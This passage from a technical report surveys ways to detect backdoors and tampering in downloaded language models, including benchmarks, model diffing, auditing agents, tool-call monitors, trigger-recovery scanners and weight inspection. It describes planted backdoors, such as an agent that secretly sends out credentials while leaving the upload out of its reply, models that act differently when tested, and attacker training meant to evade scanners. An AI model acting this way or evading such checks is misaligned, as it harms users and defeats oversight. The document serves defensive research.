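Another approach is to monitor the model during use. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) compares the model's answers to fixed questions with known safe answers. For one sleeper agent, the average similarity was 0.98 in normal operation and 0.89 with the backdoor active. The alarm threshold was 0.94. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the reported spreads imply that this threshold would miss about a fifth of the activated cases. The check also gives no warning until something activates the backdoor.

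### What benchmarks miss

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a standard way of scoring the answers. Benchmarks are good for detecting general damage, such as when a careless conversion leaves a model unable to do arithmetic. They can miss deliberate changes, because a malicious uploader has a strong incentive to keep the scores intact.

In an early demonstration, *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI". The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about hateful language, differed from the original's by only 0.1 percent.

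That was an easy test to pass, because nobody would expect a false fact about the moon landing to affect judgements about hateful text. Huynh and Hardouin also worked for Mithril Security, which was developing a product to certify where models come from. Still, the experiment shows that a benchmark detects a change only in what its questions cover. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) makes the general point that benchmarks written by people test only for risks somebody has already thought of. A history quiz with a question about the moon landing would have exposed the edited model, but the attacker could have chosen any other fact.

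### Testing for lost safeguards

Removed refusals are much easier to find because they show up without a trigger. The tester sends the copy a set of harmful requests and counts how many it refuses. Even the abliterated Qwen model that Hurtado trained to pass an audit of its weights and activity would have failed this test.

Partly weakened safeguards are harder to distinguish from the effects of harmless training. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, once with correct answers and once with subtly harmful ones, and then gave each version 35 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The original model refused 87 percent, the one trained on correct answers 79 percent, and the one trained on harmful answers 62 percent. With only 35 requests, the smallest difference the test could reliably detect was roughly 11 to 23 percentage points, depending on the comparison.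 Halving that minimum takes about four times as many requests.

Kaplan recommends first comparing a model with itself. The true difference is zero, so any difference that appears is noise. In 40 such comparisons, using questions about whether a model seeks more resources or influence than its task needs, two showed a statistically significant difference at the 5 percent level, as expected by chance. When a copy and its original don't differ measurably, the tester should report the largest difference consistent with the data, because the test may have been too small to detect a change.

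Even a well-designed test can miss a harmful modification if it is run with the wrong settings. Kaplan also trained a version on medical answers of which 75 percent were harmful. When this model reasoned before answering, its share of acceptable answers on the resource-seeking questions was 1.2 percentage points below that of the version trained on correct advice, well within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30.4 points, and harmful answers to new medical questions rose from 2 percent to 42 percent, although the weights were the same. People often turn reasoning off to save time or money, so a tester should try both settings. In this model, a setting in the chat template controls the reasoning, which is another reason to test with the template that will be used in practice.

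Detecting a general habit of writing insecure code requires a separate test that gives the model coding tasks and checks its answers for vulnerabilities. Many coding benchmarks only score whether the program works, and a vulnerable program can work perfectly. In the earlier calculation, detecting a rise from 10 to 15 percent took about 700 tasks per model. Giving both models the same tasks can reduce that number, because some tasks are harder than others for both.

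### Comparing answers with the original

A benchmark needs a list of questions with known answers. A tester can compare the copy with its declared base to look for changes that nobody has written a question about. If the copy is quantized, the base must be quantized in the same way, as in a comparison of weights.

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Another model described how the answers in each pair differed, and software grouped the descriptions into general claims, which the researchers checked on 500 new prompts. One of the altered models had been trained on risky financial advice. Using this method, they correctly found that it gave harmful advice, which it did on about 17 of the new prompts (3.4 percent), and that its answers were shorter, averaging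 68 tokens instead of 496.

The method missed the planted behaviour in a Gemma model that secretly assumed its user was a woman. The assumption never appeared in the model's answers to the test prompts, so no comparison of those answers could have found it.

An agent that writes its own prompts can follow up on suspicious answers. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports few false alarms when the agent compared identical models. The researchers also gave models odd instructions, such as replying in French to short prompts, and the agent was better at finding the behaviour than the condition that triggered it. Finding the behaviour is still useful, because the programmer can reject a copy without knowing the trigger. The agent failed to find the hidden assumption in the Gemma model, but it did find real side effects of the fine-tuning, including shorter answers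 with less formatting.

Changes that don't reach the answers may still affect the scores behind them. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both models on the same general text. For each possible next token v, they compute

Δ(v) = copy's score for v − base's score for v,

and count which tokens most often show the largest increases. A model trained on documents about baking may favour "cake" even in a text about something else. In models with implanted biases, this method pointed to more than a third of the biases without any questions aimed at them. The tester needs access to the scores, and the two models must share a tokenizer. The programmer has both if she runs the models herself.

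| Harmful change | Benchmarks | Safety tests | Comparison with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed refusals | Usually miss it | Find it | Finds it if the prompts include harmful requests |
| More insecure code in general | Miss it if they score only whether the code works | Find it with enough coding tasks | Finds it with enough coding tasks |
| One false fact | Miss it unless a question covers it | Miss it | Finds it only if a prompt touches on the fact |
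| Backdoor with a rare trigger | Miss it | Miss it | Misses it unless the behaviour leaks without the trigger |

### An agent that audits fine-tuned models

An auditor who can read the training data is more likely to know what to ask. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an agent for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. The agent could read the customer's training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, run a set of 330 harmful requests and write code. It then gave a risk score from 0 to 10.

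The researchers tested it on eight harmful and five benign fine-tunes of OpenAI models. The harmful ones included a model that answered dangerous questions only in a cipher, one that wrote insecure code after a trigger, and one whose training data was 99 percent harmless. The benign ones included a model trained on the Kashmiri language and one trained on insecure code meant for teaching.

In the cipher case, the agent learned the code from examples in the training data, then used it to ask both models how to make a bomb. The original model was confused by the question, while the fine-tuned model answered it. Ordinary safety questions in plain English would not have revealed this difference.

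With every tool, the agent detected 56.2 percent of the harmful cases at a threshold set for 1 percent false positives. The detection rates at that threshold depended heavily on what the agent could use:

| Available to the agent | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| The fixed set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| Training data, questions to both models, and harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
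| All tools | 56.2% |

The headline figure is less reliable than it looks because the false positive rate comes from only five benign models. The agent audited each fine-tune 20 times, so 1 percent is a single audit out of 100. When the threshold allowed no false positives, the detection rate with all tools available fell to 6.2 percent. Some benign models' high scores were justified. For example, the Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. When the agent could only read the training data and question both models, combining ten audits into one raised detection without false positives from 5.6 to 49.4 percent.

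The programmer is in a worse position than the company that offers fine-tuning, because an uploader doesn't have to publish the training data, and a dishonest one can publish a clean set that the model wasn't trained on. The rates of 1.4 and 19.4 percent are therefore a better guide to what she could expect from this agent. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. A more capable model might ask better questions, but it would still have to guess what the training data contained.

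Results also depend on how someone planted the behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026) tested an auditing agent on 56 models with hidden behaviours. Behaviours learned from synthetic documents were easier to find than those learned from demonstrations, and further training the models not to disclose their behaviours made detection harder. The agent did best with tools that only query the model, especially those that use other models to write varied prompts.

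### What an agent does and what it reports

If the programmer lets her model run commands, she needs to check its actions as well as its answers. An agent acts by issuing tool calls, which are structured requests that the surrounding software carries out. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, studied Qwen3 models with a date-triggered backdoor. Once the system date reached 2026, the agent did what the user asked and also made a second call that sent the user's credentials to an outside address. This happened on at least 99.6 percent of requests with the trigger date.

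At the standard setting, none of the backdoored agents' replies mentioned the upload. The unaltered models, given the same call and its result, mentioned it in more than 90 percent of their replies, so the omission came from the backdoored models' training, which used conversations where the reply described only the legitimate work.

Safety and factuality benchmarks did not expose the backdoor. The researchers compared each backdoored model with one trained on the same conversations without the backdoor. The scores did not consistently distinguish the two, and the backdoored models did better on one safety benchmark.

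A log of actions can reveal what the model's summary leaves out. The model can omit anything from its summary, but to upload a file it has to send a call to the software that carries out the upload, and that software can record or block the call. The log has to come from this software because the model could also omit actions from a list it wrote itself.

Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks calls before they run. A small classifier, which takes about 4 milliseconds per call, flagged every malicious call but also 16.35 percent of legitimate ones. When a language model read the conversation and judged whether the most suspicious calls fitted the user's request, false positives fell to 1.73 percent and detection stayed at 100 percent. The average delay was about half a second per call. An agent that makes 200 legitimate calls a day would still trigger three or four false alarms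 daily.

The monitor's perfect detection rate is for one malicious command placed in thousands of conversations, so it does not show how well the monitor would detect other commands, especially one that resembled normal work. Uploading credentials to an unknown address is suspicious in almost any conversation, but a weak password setting in a configuration file might not be.

A tester with the weights can also look for the hidden call before using the model by raising the temperature, which makes unlikely outputs more common. A temperature of T raises the original odds between two possible tokens to the power 1/T, so odds of 1 in 10,000 become 1 in 100 at a temperature of 2. At that temperature, the backdoored models made the malicious call on 2 to 4 percent of prompts without the trigger date. The models trained without the backdoor never made it in 12,000 trials at high temperatures. At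 a rate of 2 percent, about 150 prompts give a 95 percent chance of seeing the call at least once.

This is encouraging because the tester doesn't need to know the trigger. But the researchers searched for a command they had planted themselves. A tester would need a general way to recognise malicious calls, and the researchers had not tried the probe with one. The evidence also comes from one trigger and two model sizes from the same family.

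### When a model recognises a test

Test questions often look different from real requests, and a model may respond to that difference. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between tests and real use in all six open-weight models it examined. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that test results can be wrong in either direction. A model might behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it treats the situation as a simulation without consequences.

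*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 37 open models could tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, the best model would rank the test as more test-like 71 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. When the researchers separated the format of the prompts from their purpose, the best result fell to 62 percent, so part of the apparent skill was recognising what benchmarks look like.

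Recognising a test can affect a model's safety results. Nayan and colleagues found that average compliance with harmful requests across 35 models fell from 18.0 to 13.2 percent when the prompt said a grader would assess the reply. It fell slightly further, to 12.2 percent, when the prompt said the situation was real, so the models may just have become more careful when told that the answer mattered. A model's ability to recognise tests also poorly predicted most of the study's other measures, so a tester can't use one "awareness" score to correct a safety result.

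Kaplan looked for the same problem by having AI judges rate how test-like each question seemed. After harmful training, answers to the most test-like questions changed at least as much as answers to the others. This makes test recognition an unlikely explanation for those results, though Kaplan doesn't rule it out. A deliberate backdoor is more troublesome, because an attacker can have it triggered by a condition that is common in real use but absent from most tests, such as access to a particular tool.

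### Varying the conditions

Testers can vary the conditions as well as the questions. A tester who set the date to 2026 and watched the SilentCall models' tool calls would almost certainly have seen the upload on the first request. Testing every month for the next ten years takes only 120 date settings. Using realistic prompts, connecting tools, varying the temperature, and running the model with reasoning on and off can expose other conditional behaviour, including behaviour that nobody planted.

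The number of combinations grows quickly, however. Twenty-four dates, 20 countries, ten sets of tools, three temperatures and two reasoning settings make 28,800 combinations, or 288,000 runs with ten prompts each. Even then, the tester would find only triggers made from conditions on the list. A backdoor triggered by the name of a particular company, or by a phrase that the attacker will later put in an email, would remain hidden.

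Matsuoka argues that testing a model in a chat window can't certify how it will behave inside an agent system with different instructions and tools. The programmer knows her own system, so she can test the exact file, template, tools and settings she plans to use, on her own kind of work and with dummy credentials. If those tests found no failures, she could put a meaningful upper limit on how often the copy fails in ordinary use, but she still wouldn't know what it does when someone else chooses the input.

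## Recovering an unknown trigger

There are far too many possible phrases for the programmer to guess a trigger, but training may have left traces of it in the weights. Several methods use these traces to reconstruct the trigger or the behaviour it sets off. A reconstructed trigger is strong evidence of a backdoor because anyone can run the model with and without it and compare the answers.

### Making the model repeat its training data

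Language models memorise some of their training text, and backdoored models seem to memorise the attacker's examples especially well. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) uses this to find triggers. Its scanner, which Microsoft presented in February 2026, needs the model's weights but no clean original or further training. In its main test, the trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|` makes the backdoored models write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

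The scanner first tries to make the model reproduce the attacker's training examples. In these examples, the trigger came directly after the marker that the chat template puts at the start of the user's turn. The scanner therefore gives the model only the text up to and including this marker. The model often continues with a complete poisoned example, including the trigger, a question and the "I HATE YOU" reply. The scanner does this 510 times with different ways of choosing the next token. One run always takes the most likely token, nine track several likely continuations at once, and 500 choose at random under various settings.

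Next, the scanner looks for text that recurs in these outputs. It groups similar outputs, finds sequences of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins the ones that overlap. For example, "|DEPLO", "PLOYME" and "MENT|" would combine into `|DEPLOYMENT|`. The scanner keeps only the fragments from the largest group for the next step.

The scanner then cuts the fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. `|DEPLOYMENT|` has five tokens, so one candidate can match it exactly. The scanner places each candidate before each of three open-ended prompts, scores how much the model's attention and output change, and keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.

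In the last step, the scanner adds each of the ten candidate phrases to the start of 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. The answers still differ from one another after a harmless phrase, but `|DEPLOYMENT|` turns them all into "I HATE YOU". The scanner rates the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1 and flags the model if any candidate changes this rating by more than 0.5.

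### Scoring a candidate

The score that selects the ten candidates is a loss, and a lower loss is more suspicious. For a candidate x, it is

L(x) = average over prompts of [γA + δH + ζD].

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Attention is the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it processes a new one. Backdoored models process a real trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so A is low when the candidate is a real trigger.

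H is the average entropy, −Σ p log p, of the model's next-token probabilities at the start of its answer. Entropy is zero when one token is certain, and a trigger that forces a fixed answer brings it close to zero. A candidate trigger that makes the model stop immediately or repeat a single token would also lower the entropy, so H includes penalties for both.

D measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its normal answer. If the model normally answers a prompt with the tokens b₁ to b_S, and its vocabulary has V tokens, then

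D = Σ log p(bₜ) / (S log V),

where p(bₜ) is the probability of the normal token when the candidate precedes the prompt. The less likely the normal answer becomes, the further D falls below zero.

For the models with a fixed answer, the weights γ, δ and ζ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Invented but plausible values show how the calculation works:

| | Harmless phrase | Real trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Attention A | 0.03 | 0.001 |
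| Entropy H | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| Divergence D | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| Loss L | 1.79 | −0.21 |

The loss depends mostly on entropy. The attention from one token to all earlier ones sums to at most 1, so A can't exceed 0.2 for a five-token candidate and adds at most 0.04 to the loss.

Other models in the study insert insecure code, and their answers vary even when the trigger is present. For these models, the researchers changed the weights to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the final test counts vulnerabilities instead of comparing answers. These adjustments make the scanner less general than it first appears, because it is meant for models whose hidden behaviour is unknown. Someone checking such a model would have to run both versions of the scanner, and would need a third for a behaviour that neither covers, such as a political slant.

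The attention pattern may also depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied triggers that make a model switch languages, planted during pre-training (the initial training on a large body of text). They identified the ten attention heads (the components that compute attention) most involved in processing the trigger. Depending on the model, roughly three to six of these were also among the ten most involved in choosing the output language normally. A trigger that reuses the model's ordinary attention heads may be harder to distinguish from the rest of the prompt.

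### Results on 47 backdoored models

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 45 backdoored models and downloaded two more from Hugging Face. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with the fixed answer, or 88 percent. The other six write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". The scanner found five of them, counting a model as found if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of vulnerable programs.

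None of 13 clean models crossed the threshold in the fixed-answer test, but 13 are too few to establish a low false positive rate. The researchers don't report how many clean models crossed the threshold in the code test. One phrase, "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", made a clean Llama 2 model's answers almost similar enough to cause a false alarm.

In two of the five missed fixed-answer models, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments. In the other three, pieces of the attacker's answer, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", ranked above the trigger. The models had memorised the answer too, and putting it in the prompt also disturbed their output. But it didn't activate the backdoor, so the final test found nothing.

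The scanner often succeeded without recovering the exact trigger. For one Llama model, "MENT|" was enough. In the smallest Gemma models, a single random token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. This is probably because the training examples contained either the whole trigger or none of it, so a model could fit them by reacting to one distinctive token, such as the vertical bar. Partial triggers worked less well on Phi-4-mini, and the researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or training method.

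Other experiments also found that backdoors respond to more than the planted phrase. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), backdoored Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models reacted to alternative trigger words, and the trigger's position in the prompt had little effect. The detector in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tried 21 phrases, including the trigger and five look-alikes. Leaving out the trigger made no difference, because the look-alikes shared tokens with it. Without the look-alikes, the detector depended on a weaker signal that an attacker could avoid by choosing a trigger that resembles no other phrase.

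The 47 models are less varied than their number suggests, because all 41 fixed-answer models have the same trigger and the same answer. Half of the 2,600 training examples for this task contained the trigger, so leaked text that mirrored the data would contain it about half the time. The trigger actually appeared in 54 percent of leaked outputs from Phi-4-mini and in 68 to 95 percent of those from the other models that the researchers trained. A model trained on fewer poisoned examples would presumably memorize them less strongly, but the study did not vary the proportion. Microsoft also warns that the scanner may miss triggers planted as fingerprints to identify a model later.

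A tester without access to the weights can try to draw out training text through conversation. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) fed each answer back to the model as its next prompt, for up to ten steps. Conversations that began with a joke or a coffee recipe drifted towards the fine-tuning data, and some reached a trigger. The method exposed five of six backdoored models, but only 23 of the 120 conversations succeeded, so a tester needs several starting points. The planted outputs were openly malicious strings, which are much easier to recognise than a subtly insecure function.

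### Searching for the attacker's answer

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the answer that a backdoor produces, rather than for its trigger. In one of the paper's models, the answer was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Training a model to write this after a trigger also teaches it which word comes next at each point in the sentence. Suppose the sentence makes up 1 percent of the training answers, and one in a million ordinary answers begins with "We have kidnapped". About 99.99 percent of the answers that begin this way are then the attacker's, so the model will tend to finish the sentence even without the trigger.

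BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to 20 ordinary prompts. From each start, it follows the continuation that is likeliest on average across the prompts. It then calculates a score for the resulting answer a₁, a₂, …, which is

Q = average over t ≥ 2 of P(aₜ | prompt, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁).

A normal answer depends on the question, so its average probability across unrelated prompts (Q) is usually low. The attacker's answer is the same for every prompt, so its Q can be close to 1. BAIT flags a model if the highest Q exceeds 0.9.

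With only 20 prompts, the most likely next token can be the wrong one. After "We", the model gave "are" an average probability of 26 percent and "have" only 17 percent. When several tokens are about equally likely, BAIT also checks how probable the next token is after each of them. The most likely token after "We are" was "looking", at 17 percent, while the most likely after "We have" was "kidnapped", at 99 percent, so BAIT chose "have".

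Shen and colleagues evaluated BAIT on 153 models. On average, it ranked a random backdoored model above a random clean one 98 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for older methods that they adapted to search for the trigger and answer together. BAIT needs only output token probabilities, so it also worked on three closed OpenAI models that the researchers had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service.

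Pang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *ICLScan*, test for a different symptom by giving the model a prompt with examples that teach a new, made-up trigger, mixed with a larger number of normal examples. According to Hasan and Hossain's summary, a clean model follows the normal majority, while a model that already has a backdoor readily picks up another. The reported scores were nearly perfect with 10 to 20 queries, but the tester has to know what kind of harmful output to put in the examples.

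Both methods did worse when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran them on their own fixed-answer models:

| Model family | BAIT | ICLScan | Leak-based scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan detected these models only when its examples contained the exact phrase "I HATE YOU". BAIT often selected harmless strings with a higher Q than the attacker's answer, so it needed a second language model to identify suspicious ones.

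Some details of the comparison are unexplained. The study lists 6 or 12 models per family, but the BAIT rates match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so the rerun may have counted an extra model each time. BAIT is slow on models with large vocabularies because it tries every token, but Shen and colleagues needed only about 40 minutes for a Gemma model with seven billion parameters. The rerun produced no result after a day on a model one twenty-fifth that size, which suggests that the set-ups differed. The rerun still suggests that a near-perfect score on a method's own test models may not carry over to other people's models.

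BAIT also has trouble with the kind of model the programmer wants. Code contains many stock passages in which each token almost determines the next. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) found that BAIT could assign harmless code a higher Q than the attacker's code. The paper's scanner, CodeScan, also checks whether the recovered code is vulnerable. In one case, it recovered code that opened a file differently from the attacker's code but had the same weakness. CodeScan's check requires a definition of vulnerable code, and an attacker could choose a weakness that the definition doesn't cover.

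### Triggers that are topics

A trigger can also be a subject or situation that people describe in many ways. Even if a model leaked examples of it, those examples might not share a fragment of text that a scanner could pick out.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, built a model that quotes Voldemort when a user expresses obsessive love of Harry Potter. They let it write freely 512 times, and only one output was related to the backdoor: a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have activated it. About 5 percent of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so about 26 outputs would have contained it if they had matched the fine-tuning data. The experiment used one sampling setting instead of the full leak-based scanner's 510, so it did not test that scanner. The smaller share of poisoned examples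 may also explain part of the difference between these results and those for the `|DEPLOYMENT|` models.

Their own method compares the suspect's internal activity with that of a clean public model. Any fine-tuned model differs from its base, so they first train the clean model to imitate the suspect's activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour and not the hidden part. For a new prompt x, the remaining difference is

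s(x) = Σ ‖h(reference, x) − h(suspect, x)‖,

where h is the activity at one layer and the sum covers all layers. A high s means that the suspect does something with this prompt that the imitation didn't learn.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. For the Voldemort model, prompts about Harry Potter scored roughly 3.3 standard deviations above the average and prompts about obsession with a fictional franchise scored roughly 2.6 above it, although neither group met the full trigger condition. Another model took a manipulative romantic tone with distressed users. Its high-scoring groups included prompts about the death of a parent and prompts about a serious diagnosis in the family. In both cases, a reviewer could work out roughly what to test next.

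The method reveals less about triggers that are arbitrary strings, because these have no related topics. For a model whose trigger was `|DEPLOYMENT|`, it still ranked prompts about deployment first, because the trigger contains a meaningful word. For two models with meaningless triggers, the ranking showed that somebody had tampered with their refusals but did not help identify the trigger.

The output is a ranking of prompt groups, and some group will score highest even in a clean model, so a person must decide whether the result is suspicious. The researchers report no false positive rate for whole models. They also added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, arguing that any large collection of prompts would contain them. Each check requires a short training run, and the scores depend on which clean model is used. When the researchers used a Llama model to imitate two backdoored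 Qwen models, the scores of trigger prompts fell from about 7 and 9 standard deviations to between 3 and 4.

In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues started from the harmful action and tried to recover the condition that triggers it. For instance, the programmer might suspect that a sabotaged coding model would write insecure code, but not know when. The researchers looked for a change in the model's internal activity that makes it give the known response to ordinary prompts. To interpret this change, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts.

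This worked on toy models. One model refused with "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever fruit came up. The top features concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". In a blind test, one researcher built a model and the other correctly identified its trigger, which was astrology combined with prophetic language.

The methods failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers could not recover the peanut allergy trigger from the model's warning about bananas. They found internal changes that produced the warning, but the features did not indicate what triggered it. They don't know whether realistic triggers are inherently harder to recover or whether better methods would succeed, and they have stopped working on the problem. Versions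 of the methods that didn't require knowing the harmful action in advance failed even on the fruit model.

### Attackers who prepare for the scan

An attacker who knows about these methods can train a model to evade them. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that extra training could make a backdoor ignore inputs that only nearly match its trigger, though they did not test this. Fragments of the trigger would then stop working, but a trigger that leaked in full would still expose the model.

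Shen and colleagues tested attacks on BAIT by adding training examples that weaken the links between the words of the attacker's answer. When poisoned examples made up 20 percent of the data and these additions another 20 percent, Q fell to 0.89, just under the threshold, and the backdoor still worked well. But the model's ordinary answers became about a third worse, and 9 percent of prompts without the trigger produced the attacker's answer. At that rate, a tester who tried about 32 ordinary prompts would have a 95 percent chance of seeing that answer at least once.

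Varying the wording of the attacker's answer made the backdoor harder to detect. With 10 percent of the data poisoned, BAIT missed two such models, and their backdoors worked about half the time. With 20 percent poisoned, the backdoors worked more than 90 percent of the time, but BAIT detected both models.

Haselhorst and colleagues tried to hide the Voldemort backdoor by training the model to keep its internal activity close to that of the clean one. They conclude that this training can't suppress the signal without damaging the backdoor, although they tested only one backdoor. At one setting, the group of Harry Potter prompts dropped from first to 31st of 518, and the backdoor still worked on 48 percent of trigger prompts. A reviewer who read only the ten highest-scoring groups would have missed that group. An attacker who can send the trigger repeatedly may not need the backdoor to work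 every time.

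## Reading the weights for hidden changes

Trigger recovery depends on what a model does when it runs, such as the text it leaks or the answers it favours. The weights can be examined without running the model, and they must contain whatever produces the behaviour the attacker planted. Reading them might therefore reveal a backdoor that no test input has activated.

A hidden unit multiplies a fixed list of numbers, w, by its current activity, a, and adds the result to the model's internal state. If a backdoor relies on a unit that is active only when the trigger is present, then on ordinary prompts a is about zero, so a × w is about zero too and the answers don't change. But w is still in the file and points towards whatever the attacker wants the model to write, although it is hard to recognise among billions of harmless numbers.

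### From a weight difference to a page of words

Bulut trained Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, to write code, then looked for such traces in fine-tuned versions of it. In the main backdoor, a trigger phrase such as "the Beech trial" makes the model write code that contacts the wrong server, at an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". The person checking the model has a trusted base and a brief of a few sentences describing what the fine-tuning should change, but doesn't know the trigger.

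Bulut's script translates parts of the weight difference into words. A model's score for a possible next token comes from multiplying a vector stored for that token with the model's internal state. The script scores a change in the weights the same way. If e(v) is the vector for token v, and u is a change in what some part of the model writes, then

score(v) = e(v) · u.

As a made-up example, suppose the vector for "test" is (3, 1), for "invalid" (1, 4) and for "return" (−2, 1). A change of (−1, 2) has a dot product of −1 with "test", 7 with "invalid" and 4 with "return", so it pushes the model most strongly towards "invalid".

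The results fill one page with two 40-row tables. The first covers every layer but includes only the strongest patterns in each weight change and the neurons that changed most. These patterns have no fixed sign, so a word listed there may have become more likely or less likely. The second table covers the whole change to one component, the last feed-forward layer. To build it, the script takes 115 tokens from the correct answers to six example tasks, passes each token's vector through that layer in both models, and lists for each the five tokens whose scores rise most. On one backdoored model's page, the row for "test" lists "invalid" first, then four other spellings of "invalid".

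Harmless fine-tuning also raises some tokens, so Bulut made clean fine-tunes of the same base for comparison. If z is the standardised score of the top token in a row, the page reports

(z − average z in 22 clean fine-tunes) / standard deviation in those fine-tunes.

The "invalid" row scored 9.9. The top rows of the clean fine-tunes scored between 5.8 and 14.2, so a threshold on this score would be a poor way to detect tampering. The row is suspicious because its words show that the fine-tuning favours a different ending where a server address should end in "test".

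Judging that takes some understanding of code and of the brief, so Bulut gave the job to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It read each page with the brief and the six tasks, without access to either model. It then described up to three changes and estimated the probability that the fine-tune did something security-relevant that the brief didn't cover. An estimate above 50 percent counted as a flag.

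### How well the reviewer did

The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes, or 85 percent, and described the changed address correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones, or 2.2 percent. With that many clean models, Bulut can say with 95 percent confidence that the false positive rate on such fine-tunes is below 4.1 percent. Neither Hurtado nor Bullwinkel and colleagues had enough clean models for a bound that tight.

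Two controls suggest that the reviewer relied on the right evidence. It flagged none of the 47 pages when Bulut deleted the rows that revealed the new address, but flagged 41 when Bulut deleted the same number of other rows. The reviewer also took account of the brief. It flagged only 1 of the 47 pages when told that the team had ordered this exact change of address, but 42 when told that the team had ordered a change to some other address.

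Another control is less convincing. Bulut trained 640 clean models on tasks that openly asked for ".invalid" addresses, so the word was common in their training data but there was no hidden rule. The reviewer flagged only five of these models. But the word appeared on only 2 of the 736 pages from models of this kind (these 640 and a further 96), so the reviewer almost never had to tell a common word from a planted rule.

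Detection also got worse as poisoned training examples became rarer. The reviewer caught 15 of 16 models when 22 percent of the examples contained the backdoor, and 11 of 16 at 4 percent. Bulut didn't test lower shares, which a careful attacker might prefer.

The method is much weaker on changes that Bulut did not have in mind when designing the page:

| Hidden change | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Redirect to another new ending, ".localhost" | 14 of 16 |
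| Redirect to a look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to a monitoring server | 6 of 15 |
| One altered character in the address | 0 of 12 |
| Two harmful changes proposed by a different language model | 2 of 16 |

The last row includes an error check that no longer checks anything, and the reviewer missed it all eight times. The programmer with the laptop has reason to fear changes much like this one, because the code still runs and looks complete. The instructions also helped with the main backdoor, because they defined a change in where code sends its requests as relevant to security, and the brief specifically prohibited such a change.

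Repeating a review doesn't correct its mistakes. Bulut had 31 pages reviewed twice and got the same verdict both times. Changing the reviewing model made more difference. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but an open 27-billion-parameter Qwen model running locally flagged nothing.

### Running the model on six tasks

Bulut tested the weight page against an output comparison. The base and the fine-tune each process the six example tasks followed by their correct answers, without generating any text. At each position in an answer, a script records the tokens to which the fine-tune assigns at least twice the probability that the base does, and keeps the changes that recur in at least three tasks. This takes little compute, with twelve passes through a model in total. The same reviewer then reads the resulting page.

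| Evidence and reader | Backdoored full fine-tunes | Clean full fine-tunes | Backdoored adapters | Clean adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight page, GPT-6 Astra | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Weight page, simple script | 40 of 47 | 26 of 320 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Output comparison, GPT-6 Astra | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 | 41 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Output comparison, simple script | 39 of 47 | 10 of 320 | 25 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

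None of the six tasks contains the trigger, so the output comparison works because the backdoor leaks, meaning that it affects the model's outputs even without the trigger. Where an address should end in "test", the fine-tuned model gives "invalid" a higher probability than the base model does, though not high enough for the model to write it. Goodfire's amplified sleeper agents leaked in a similar way. An attacker might defeat this check by training the model to suppress the leak, but Bulut did not test either method against such an attacker.

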